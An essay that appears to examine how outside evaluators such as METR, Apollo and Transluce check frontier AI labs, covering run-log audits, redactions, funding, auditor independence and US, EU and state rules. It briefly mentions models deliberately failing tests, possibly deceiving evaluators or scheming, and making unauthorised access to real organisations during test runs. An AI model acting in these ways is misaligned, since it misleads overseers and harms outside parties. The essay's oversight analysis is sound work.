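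METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which could exaggerate the later growth. If so, the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Access to internal data helped METR confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Other things besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

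AI's share of the speedup matters because Anthropic's threshold requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress. If growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. The same rough calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's confidence interval. So METR's measurement doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, even if the 80% figure is right. The measurement is also an average over about a year, and the pace may have been higher at the end of that year.

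The 80% figure is the weakest part of the assessment, and more access might not improve it much. Nobody could observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Interviews help explain where researchers use AI and what still slows them down, but in METR's earlier trial, experienced programmers could not tell whether AI was making them faster. Anthropic could learn more by withholding AI from randomly chosen projects, but METR struggled to recruit programmers for a similar study, which suggests that staff would resist. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

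Interviews were more useful for finding out what AI could not do. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers described "signs of life" that a benchmark score would not have revealed, and these suggested that such contributions could come soon.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Even so, METR could compare Anthropic's claim with internal data, which it could not have done using only the company's published reports.

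### Inspecting the records behind a test

Embedded evaluators could also check the tests that developers use to choose a capability tier. They can ask for the records of a test, while a reviewer with only a written report has to trust that it ran as described. A small team could not do this for every test, so it should probably start with results just below a threshold.

An evaluator can start with the run logs, which record what the model received, what it did and how the grader scored it. The evaluator can use them to confirm that the test took place, recalculate the score and see whether the model cheated, gave up or hit a technical fault.

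Nobody can read all the logs of a large set of tests. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it first checked. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Random samples are therefore useful for catching common faults, such as careless grading, but often miss rare ones. An automated search can cover every log, but it may miss problems its designers did not anticipate. To find runs that were never logged, an evaluator could compare the logs with a record kept by a different system, such as the list of jobs on the company's computers.

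Evaluators should next confirm which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the developer tested. They can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. If the tested and released models have the same hash, they have the same weights. This check would settle a question that has come up repeatedly since METR's work on GPT-4.

The released model may behave differently from the tested one even if their hashes match, because the developer may give it different instructions, tools or filters. Compressing a model to run it more cheaply changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In that case the evaluator would have to repeat some of the tests on the released version, starting with those whose results were closest to a threshold.

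An embedded evaluator can compare a test's elicitation settings (the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of text that the testers allowed) with what the company's own engineers use every day. If engineers let their agents work through 100 million tokens and testers stopped at 10 million, the test probably understated the model's ability, as the AI Security Institute's cyber range results suggest. Few outsiders could make this comparison, because developers don't usually publish how their staff get the best results from a model.

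When the settings match, the evaluator knows that the testers tried about as hard as the company normally does. This matters because the developer has an incentive to stop early. But the match doesn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability or show whether the model was deliberately failing.

Excluding runs can change a result even if no one alters a score. Suppose a developer starts 100 runs, discards 20 because of technical faults, and reports 24 successes in the remaining 80, or 30%. The true rate would be 44% if all the discarded runs would have succeeded and 24% if all would have failed. An evaluator who knows how many runs the developer started can calculate this range and check whether the threshold lies inside it.

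Results can also contain missing data, like the unanswered question in Anthropic's staff survey, which METR learned of only through correspondence. Someone with access to the original responses could have found the gap by counting them. The evaluator can also use dates to check whether the developer saw the scores before deciding which runs to exclude. The records can't establish whether a discarded run was really spoiled by a fault, so the evaluator would have to read some of those runs or repeat them.

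With a complete list of internal models, evaluators can check whether they are looking at the right one. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR depended on each company to say which of its models were the most capable. Someone inside could compare that answer with the models available in employees' tools and with records of large training runs. If all three match, the company has probably not left out any model that its staff commonly use.

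A small, restricted project might still be missing from all of them. A list of names also does not show which model is the most dangerous, since a model trained further for hacking could be better at it than a larger general model. The list goes out of date as soon as training produces a new checkpoint. The scope of an assessment can create a similar gap. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so a reassuring result would provide little evidence about a model from another run.

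Finally, an evaluator can ask who approved the tier decision, when, and which documents they had. If the approval is dated before the last test finished, that test cannot have informed it. The evaluator can also compare successive drafts to see whether a finding became more reassuring before publication, as Anthropic's estimate of its research speed-up did.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make a senior employee formally responsible for reviewing embedded evaluators' findings, which would make it harder for a warning to get lost between teams. It would also give evaluators a specific person to interview. But that employee could sign off without understanding the evidence, or might have made the same decision even if the results had been worse. Before the next test, evaluators could ask the employee which result would change the decision, and write down the answer.

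## Can the checks be trusted when the lab controls access and publication?

An embedded evaluator may learn a lot, but mostly from the company's own records and employees, and the company usually has some say over how much of it gets published. The company also decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Even a skilled and honest evaluator could therefore publish a reassuring report that relies on something false, omits the best evidence, or treats the company too gently.

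### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of the speed of Anthropic's AI research. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

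METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. The same terms applied to METR's review of the August risk report, published the same day, but in that review METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Brinsa recounts. He defended them by arguing that the information had commercial value and that competitors could use it to speed up their own work.

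Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger here than it would be for most subjects. METR was investigating whether AI research was speeding up dangerously, and a detailed account of how one company had sped up its research might help others do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another interest in how the assessment read.

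METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so the redactions did not change its verdict. They mainly prevented other people from disagreeing with it in an informed way. A second reader would have been especially useful because so much of the evidence was ambiguous. Someone who doubts METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration cannot go through the same material to see whether it supports a lower figure, such as 50%.

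If readers know only that evidence was removed, they also can't tell whether it was worrying or reassuring. An evaluator could add whether the removed evidence raised or lowered its concern, and by roughly how much. That would usually reveal little about how the company trains its models.

### Publication terms at OpenAI

These terms are much better for evaluators than OpenAI's terms a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to submit their work for review and get written approval before publishing anything, and they treated both the testers' results and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Read literally, they barred a tester who was refused permission to publish from showing anyone the clause that allowed the refusal. In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets,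 but by then few people would still be using the model.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that had come out after such a review. Those reports show that testers could get approval, but not how many findings testers softened or left out because they expected to need it.

Transluce has published the terms of its pilot at OpenAI. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. If the two disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's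 board.

| Arrangement | Company's power over the text | What the evaluator may disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Written approval before publication | Little, since the contract terms are confidential |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but none could veto the report | Redactions, which METR noted only if highly relevant to its conclusions |
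| METR at Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. A major reason to put evaluators inside a company is that some dangers arise before a model's release, and Transluce will have at least one internal-only model to study. If Transluce found that this model was deceiving OpenAI's tests, the board's committee would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public would not, at least while the model stayed inside the company.

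Apollo Research obtained OpenAI's agreement to let it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI gives up very little by agreeing, because saying that evaluators could not see something does not reveal what it was. The disclosure also stops readers from assuming that Apollo looked everywhere and found nothing. But a company could still give evaluators very poor access while letting them fully disclose the limits on that access.

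A company can also delay publication. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. This is sensible for a hole in a monitoring system, which someone might exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the company can't fix that in the same way and could release the model before the finding is published.

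### Publish the evidence, or only the verdict?

Six weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argued for a different approach. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote for herself and not for METR, calls it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, she argues, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions.

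Cotra expects publication to help the companies too. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company staff from moving fast.

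She also argues that if an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator with little risk of embarrassment. An evaluator that has to explain its evidence and methods is easier to judge.

Anthropic wants evaluators to see sensitive information in private and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and others, broadly agrees. It argues that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more would not by itself tell people how far to trust a company. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers. Under the paper's proposal, the public could receive a summary or a redacted version, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators would see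 the full report.

The comparison with financial auditing works better for some questions than for others. Investors can rely on an auditor's signature without seeing the invoices because they know what rules the auditor applied. Similarly, an AI evaluator can confirm a simple fact, such as whether the tested and released models have the same weights. A trusted evaluator's yes or no is nearly as good as seeing the hashes of the two sets of weights.

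No comparable rules exist for deciding how much of a company's progress is due to AI, so a reader who gets only the answer learns little about the quality of the reasoning behind it. Cotra's case is strongest for judgements like this, but they often depend on the most sensitive data, as they did at Anthropic. A partial solution would be to give the same private material to a second evaluator, who would write a conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. The public still would not see the evidence, but it would learn whether two competent groups drew the same conclusion from it.

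The two sides may also have different secrets in mind. Cotra wants competitors to learn how a company monitors its models and trains them to behave, while Anthropic says it wants to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. A right to redact only the second kind of information would address much of Anthropic's concern, but the right METR accepted covered any non-public information. Some cases would be unclear, since a method for training models to behave may also make them more capable, and someone other than the company would need to decide those cases.

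Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the report about as well as she could, which was not true of the Anthropic assessment.

### Keeping on good terms

Even an evaluator with full control of its text might choose to go easy on a lab. METR has been unusually open about this, writing in a footnote to the Frontier Risk Report that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

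The largest concession allowed a company to withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of its non-public information. If a company withdrew, METR would not announce that it had taken part. The four companies named in the report all stayed, but under these terms readers would never hear of a fifth that had joined, disliked what METR was finding, and left.

If companies can withdraw silently, a report can misrepresent the industry even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join an evaluation and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, readers see serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this, though some companies might then decline to join.

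METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not always note these removals in the text. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

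Most of these choices are defensible individually, since any careful author drops claims that are weak and beside the point. But METR may have been stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, because only the unflattering ones could damage its relationships with companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms were better than earlier ones, under which companies had to approve some of its reports. It also wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

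METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because publicly criticizing Anthropic did not end their relationship. In May 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research, and added that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. However, METR had still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and a finding that the risk was too high would test the relationship more.

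### Who pays the evaluators?

Donors fund METR, which refuses money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

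METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates, and uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that fell out with METR could therefore withdraw free model use for that other work, as well as access for the next evaluation.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. For the current pilot, Transluce is taking no payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

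Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial dependence is fairly easy to avoid if donors are generous, but operational dependence is much harder to avoid because only Anthropic can supply its internal data. An organisation that hires for this work and builds its reputation on it needs the company's continued goodwill, even if it takes no money from the company.

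*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that audits use standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI already has rules on conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. Brundage and his co-authors also call for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's listed authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably benefit if auditing grew, but these recommendations would constrain them too.

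### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need lab employees who will speak to them frankly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

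ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

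Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

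The public evidence does not show which account is right. The accounts may be partly compatible, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. A company that gives outsiders access has good reason to enforce such rules, because otherwise it would have to assume that anything it showed them might leak.

The effect on other employees is much the same whoever is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their departure had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. An employee who sees a colleague lose a job over contact with METR, and doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, will probably say less the next time an evaluator asks a question, and the people with the most worrying information may be the most cautious.

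OpenAI could reduce this problem by writing down the rules before each assessment. Staff would know which subjects they could discuss, whom to ask when unsure, and that they would not be punished for an honest answer within those limits. The terms it announced about six weeks after the first reports of the dismissals are narrower and provide approved contacts for Apollo's team. That protects the people on the list but makes evaluators less likely to hear from anyone else.

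### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' dependence comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial that they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Certain factories there had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

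The researchers took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to new rules. Under these rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory no longer paid them;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, about a fifth of them, to check the auditors' work;
- in the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

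Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that the old system's incentives made reports less truthful, and that it did not simply attract dishonest people.

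The repeat measurements probably did a lot to deter auditors from cheating. If engineers recheck a random fifth of readings, an auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance that they won't recheck it, but an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance that they'll miss all ten. The researchers introduced several changes together, though, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from these checks.

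The general lesson from Gujarat, that an auditor's choices can depend on who selects and pays it, almost certainly applies to AI. But METR already takes no fees, so paying it from a central fund would not change much. METR does depend on companies for access, so the closest equivalent to Gujarat's central fund would be a body outside the companies that decided which evaluators got access. A company could then not keep out an evaluator that had criticised it.

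Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators. Gujarat had many firms that could take the same readings, whereas perhaps one or two organisations could repeat METR's work on the pace of AI research. Random assignment is more practical for common tasks, such as checking run logs or grading, and would become easier as the field grew.

Repeat checks work well in AI evaluation when a question has a right answer. A second evaluator can recalculate a score, recount survey responses or read the same transcripts. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broader check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors, with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. But while an engineer can check a chimney reading with a second instrument, no instrument gives the true probability that a model is scheming, so a second evaluator who disagreed about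 that would not have proved the first one wrong.

The cluster of readings just below the limit may be the most useful detail for overseeing AI. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace, when one of its private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is a single case and can't establish a pattern. But if someone collected the results behind many tier decisions at many companies, and far too many fell just short of a threshold, that would be a reason to look closely at how the companies had produced them. Companies would have to publish the numbers as well as the decisions for this to work.

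### If the company is lying

All these remedies mainly address the evaluator's honesty. A company might also deceive an honest evaluator, for example by leaving a model off a list or handing over incomplete records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They differ largely in how much the auditor must take on trust.

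| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
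| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor still cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough that the auditor can rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

So no available audit can rule out serious deception by a determined company. To see why the difference between levels matters, suppose there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding something important. If an audit would uncover it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If the audit would uncover it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. The first audit may still catch many honest mistakes, but a clean result from it is almost useless as evidence that the company is telling the truth.

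METR's recent work at Anthropic probably falls somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered a company-wide question and drew on far more internal data than an ordinary pre-release test. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. OpenAI's pilots are narrower, so they seem closer to AAL-1, although some give evaluators more direct use of internal models.

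These levels describe how sure the auditor can be, and readers may be less sure. Anthropic's redactions did not weaken METR's grounds for its conclusions, but everyone else had to take METR's word for more of them. If the report of an AAL-4 audit were heavily redacted, the public would also have to take the auditor's word for much of it, though with better reason to trust the auditor.

The upper levels will require new technology as well as more access. Brundage and his co-authors want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on making AI systems easier to audit, and leading companies to run early trials of AAL-3 and later AAL-4. Zero-knowledge proofs would help auditors catch a secretly substituted model, but would not reveal a project the company had never mentioned.

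*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that conclusions reached with higher assurance may also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends that findings expire automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Otherwise, a deceptive company could behave well during an audit and change its practices afterwards.

For now, outsiders would be most likely to learn of a deliberate deception by a company from an employee who knew about it. Evaluators can make that easier by working on site and asking good questions, but the employee has to believe it is safe to answer.

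## When do outside findings bind a lab's decisions?

Under most arrangements in late 2026, a developer could release a model even if an outside evaluator reported that it belongs in a higher capability tier. This holds even when employees speak frankly to the evaluator and the company redacts nothing from the report. To judge whether a finding binds the company, it helps to ask who can demand a test, who sets the standard, and what happens after a bad result.

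When the only rule is a company's own safety framework, the company mostly decides what the rule is and whether it has been met. Anthropic wrote its thresholds, decided in September that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the one for AI research, and can revise the policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Anthropic published it. METR reviewed two sections anyway. A request from the Trust would have made a review harder for management to avoid, but it would not have required any particular response to unfavorable findings.

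### Two pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

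The board committee is the most useful part of the accord for an outside evaluator, because a bad finding can go to someone other than the managers who want to release the model. But under the accord the auditor assesses controls, and a company could have excellent monitoring and still put a model in too low a tier. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what counts as good enough.

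The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

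Six weeks later, on November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, often known as the Paris Call. The United States and China did not sign it, and of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI did.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl, contains one strong commitment. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The passage addressed to developers is much weaker, since it commits them to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives METR ten business days with a model could meet this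 commitment by continuing to do so.

The declaration has no deadlines, no common threshold for dangerous capabilities, and no penalty for a company that ignores an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

Two smaller promises could still help. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. With enough results in one place, outsiders could check for a suspicious cluster just under the thresholds, like the one in Gujarat. The governments also promised secure channels for employees to raise concerns about serious risks. Since the United States did not sign, that promise does little for most staff at Anthropic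 and OpenAI, who must rely on American law.

### Publishing, being audited and passing

A law can require a company to publish information about its tests, to let an outsider check them, or to keep a model off the market if it fails. A company can meet the first requirement without giving any outsider access to its model, though people often call all three regulation of AI testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish information. Its heavier duties apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved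 none could comply with the law by saying so, though the disclosure would be embarrassing.

SB 53 gives voluntary promises some legal force. If a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator who found that a company had skipped a promised test could therefore supply evidence for a legal case. But $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties cover. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. And Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise in the scaling policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

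New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the reports and of the developer's evaluations. Anthropic described both requirements as additions to existing California and New York laws.

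Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits start in 2028, these developers will not be able to avoid outside scrutiny just by declining to invite evaluators.

Annual audits are too infrequent for judging individual models, however. METR assessed four Anthropic models in five months in 2026, and at that rate a company would release nine or ten models between audits. Annual audits seem better suited to things that change slowly, such as whether a company keeps proper records of its tests or follows its own procedure for approving a release.

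The European Union comes closest to requiring that a model pass outside tests. Developers can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world do this work full-time, so companies might use the second exception fairly often.

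Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria and judges whether its models meet them.

The AI Act backs these promises with public enforcement. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when a company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

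In Europe, an outsider can demand a test, a public body can judge the result, and a bad result can lead to a model's removal from the market. The Commission still has to build a case that will survive a court challenge, which is difficult when experts disagree about what the evidence shows. It is less clear how far these powers extend to models that a company uses only internally, where evaluators such as Apollo expect some of the worst risks to arise.

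| Duty | What the company must do | Where it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Disclose its framework, tests or incidents | California; New York from 2027 | Whether any outsider tests the model |
| Be audited or evaluated | Let an independent party check its work or its model | Illinois from 2028; signatories of the EU code, with exceptions | What the company does about a bad finding |
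| Pass | Hold back or withdraw a model that fails | The EU, by the company's own criteria or the Commission's order | How much evidence is enough |

### Washington's unpublished framework

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but its government removed two models from the market in June 2026. It had started with a voluntary scheme. Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

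The order concerns cyber ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. It does not specify what happens if the government dislikes what it finds, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence or any other permission to release a model.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. They returned on July 1 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article called the decision arbitrary because the government had not relied on formal testing or any agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

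If that account is right, the outside finding had a larger effect than any in METR's published reviews. But nobody could have predicted that effect from a published standard, and outsiders couldn't check whether 19 days off the market was proportionate.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the general public and saying the government had asked it to. METR published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but OpenAI did not cite the evaluation as a reason for the limited release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

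Adam Conner, who also wrote the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to agree to requests. He seems right about the incentives, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but his main objection is that the government acted without clear authority from Congress, in near-total secrecy, and against a company it was already in a legal fight with.

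The legal basis was doubtful as well. Just Security pointed out that the June order cites no statute allowing compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it. Commerce instead used export law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law is a poor fit. One theory is that giving foreigners access to a model exports the sensitive information it might produce, but that information does not exist until someone asks for it, and the department's position is that potential access alone is not an export. Commerce could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

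Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner's Lawfare article lists what outsiders therefore don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could stop the UK's AI Security Institute from testing American models before their release, as the institute did with Opus 5 in July. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a reasonable compromise in which officials would keep the benchmarks classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review.

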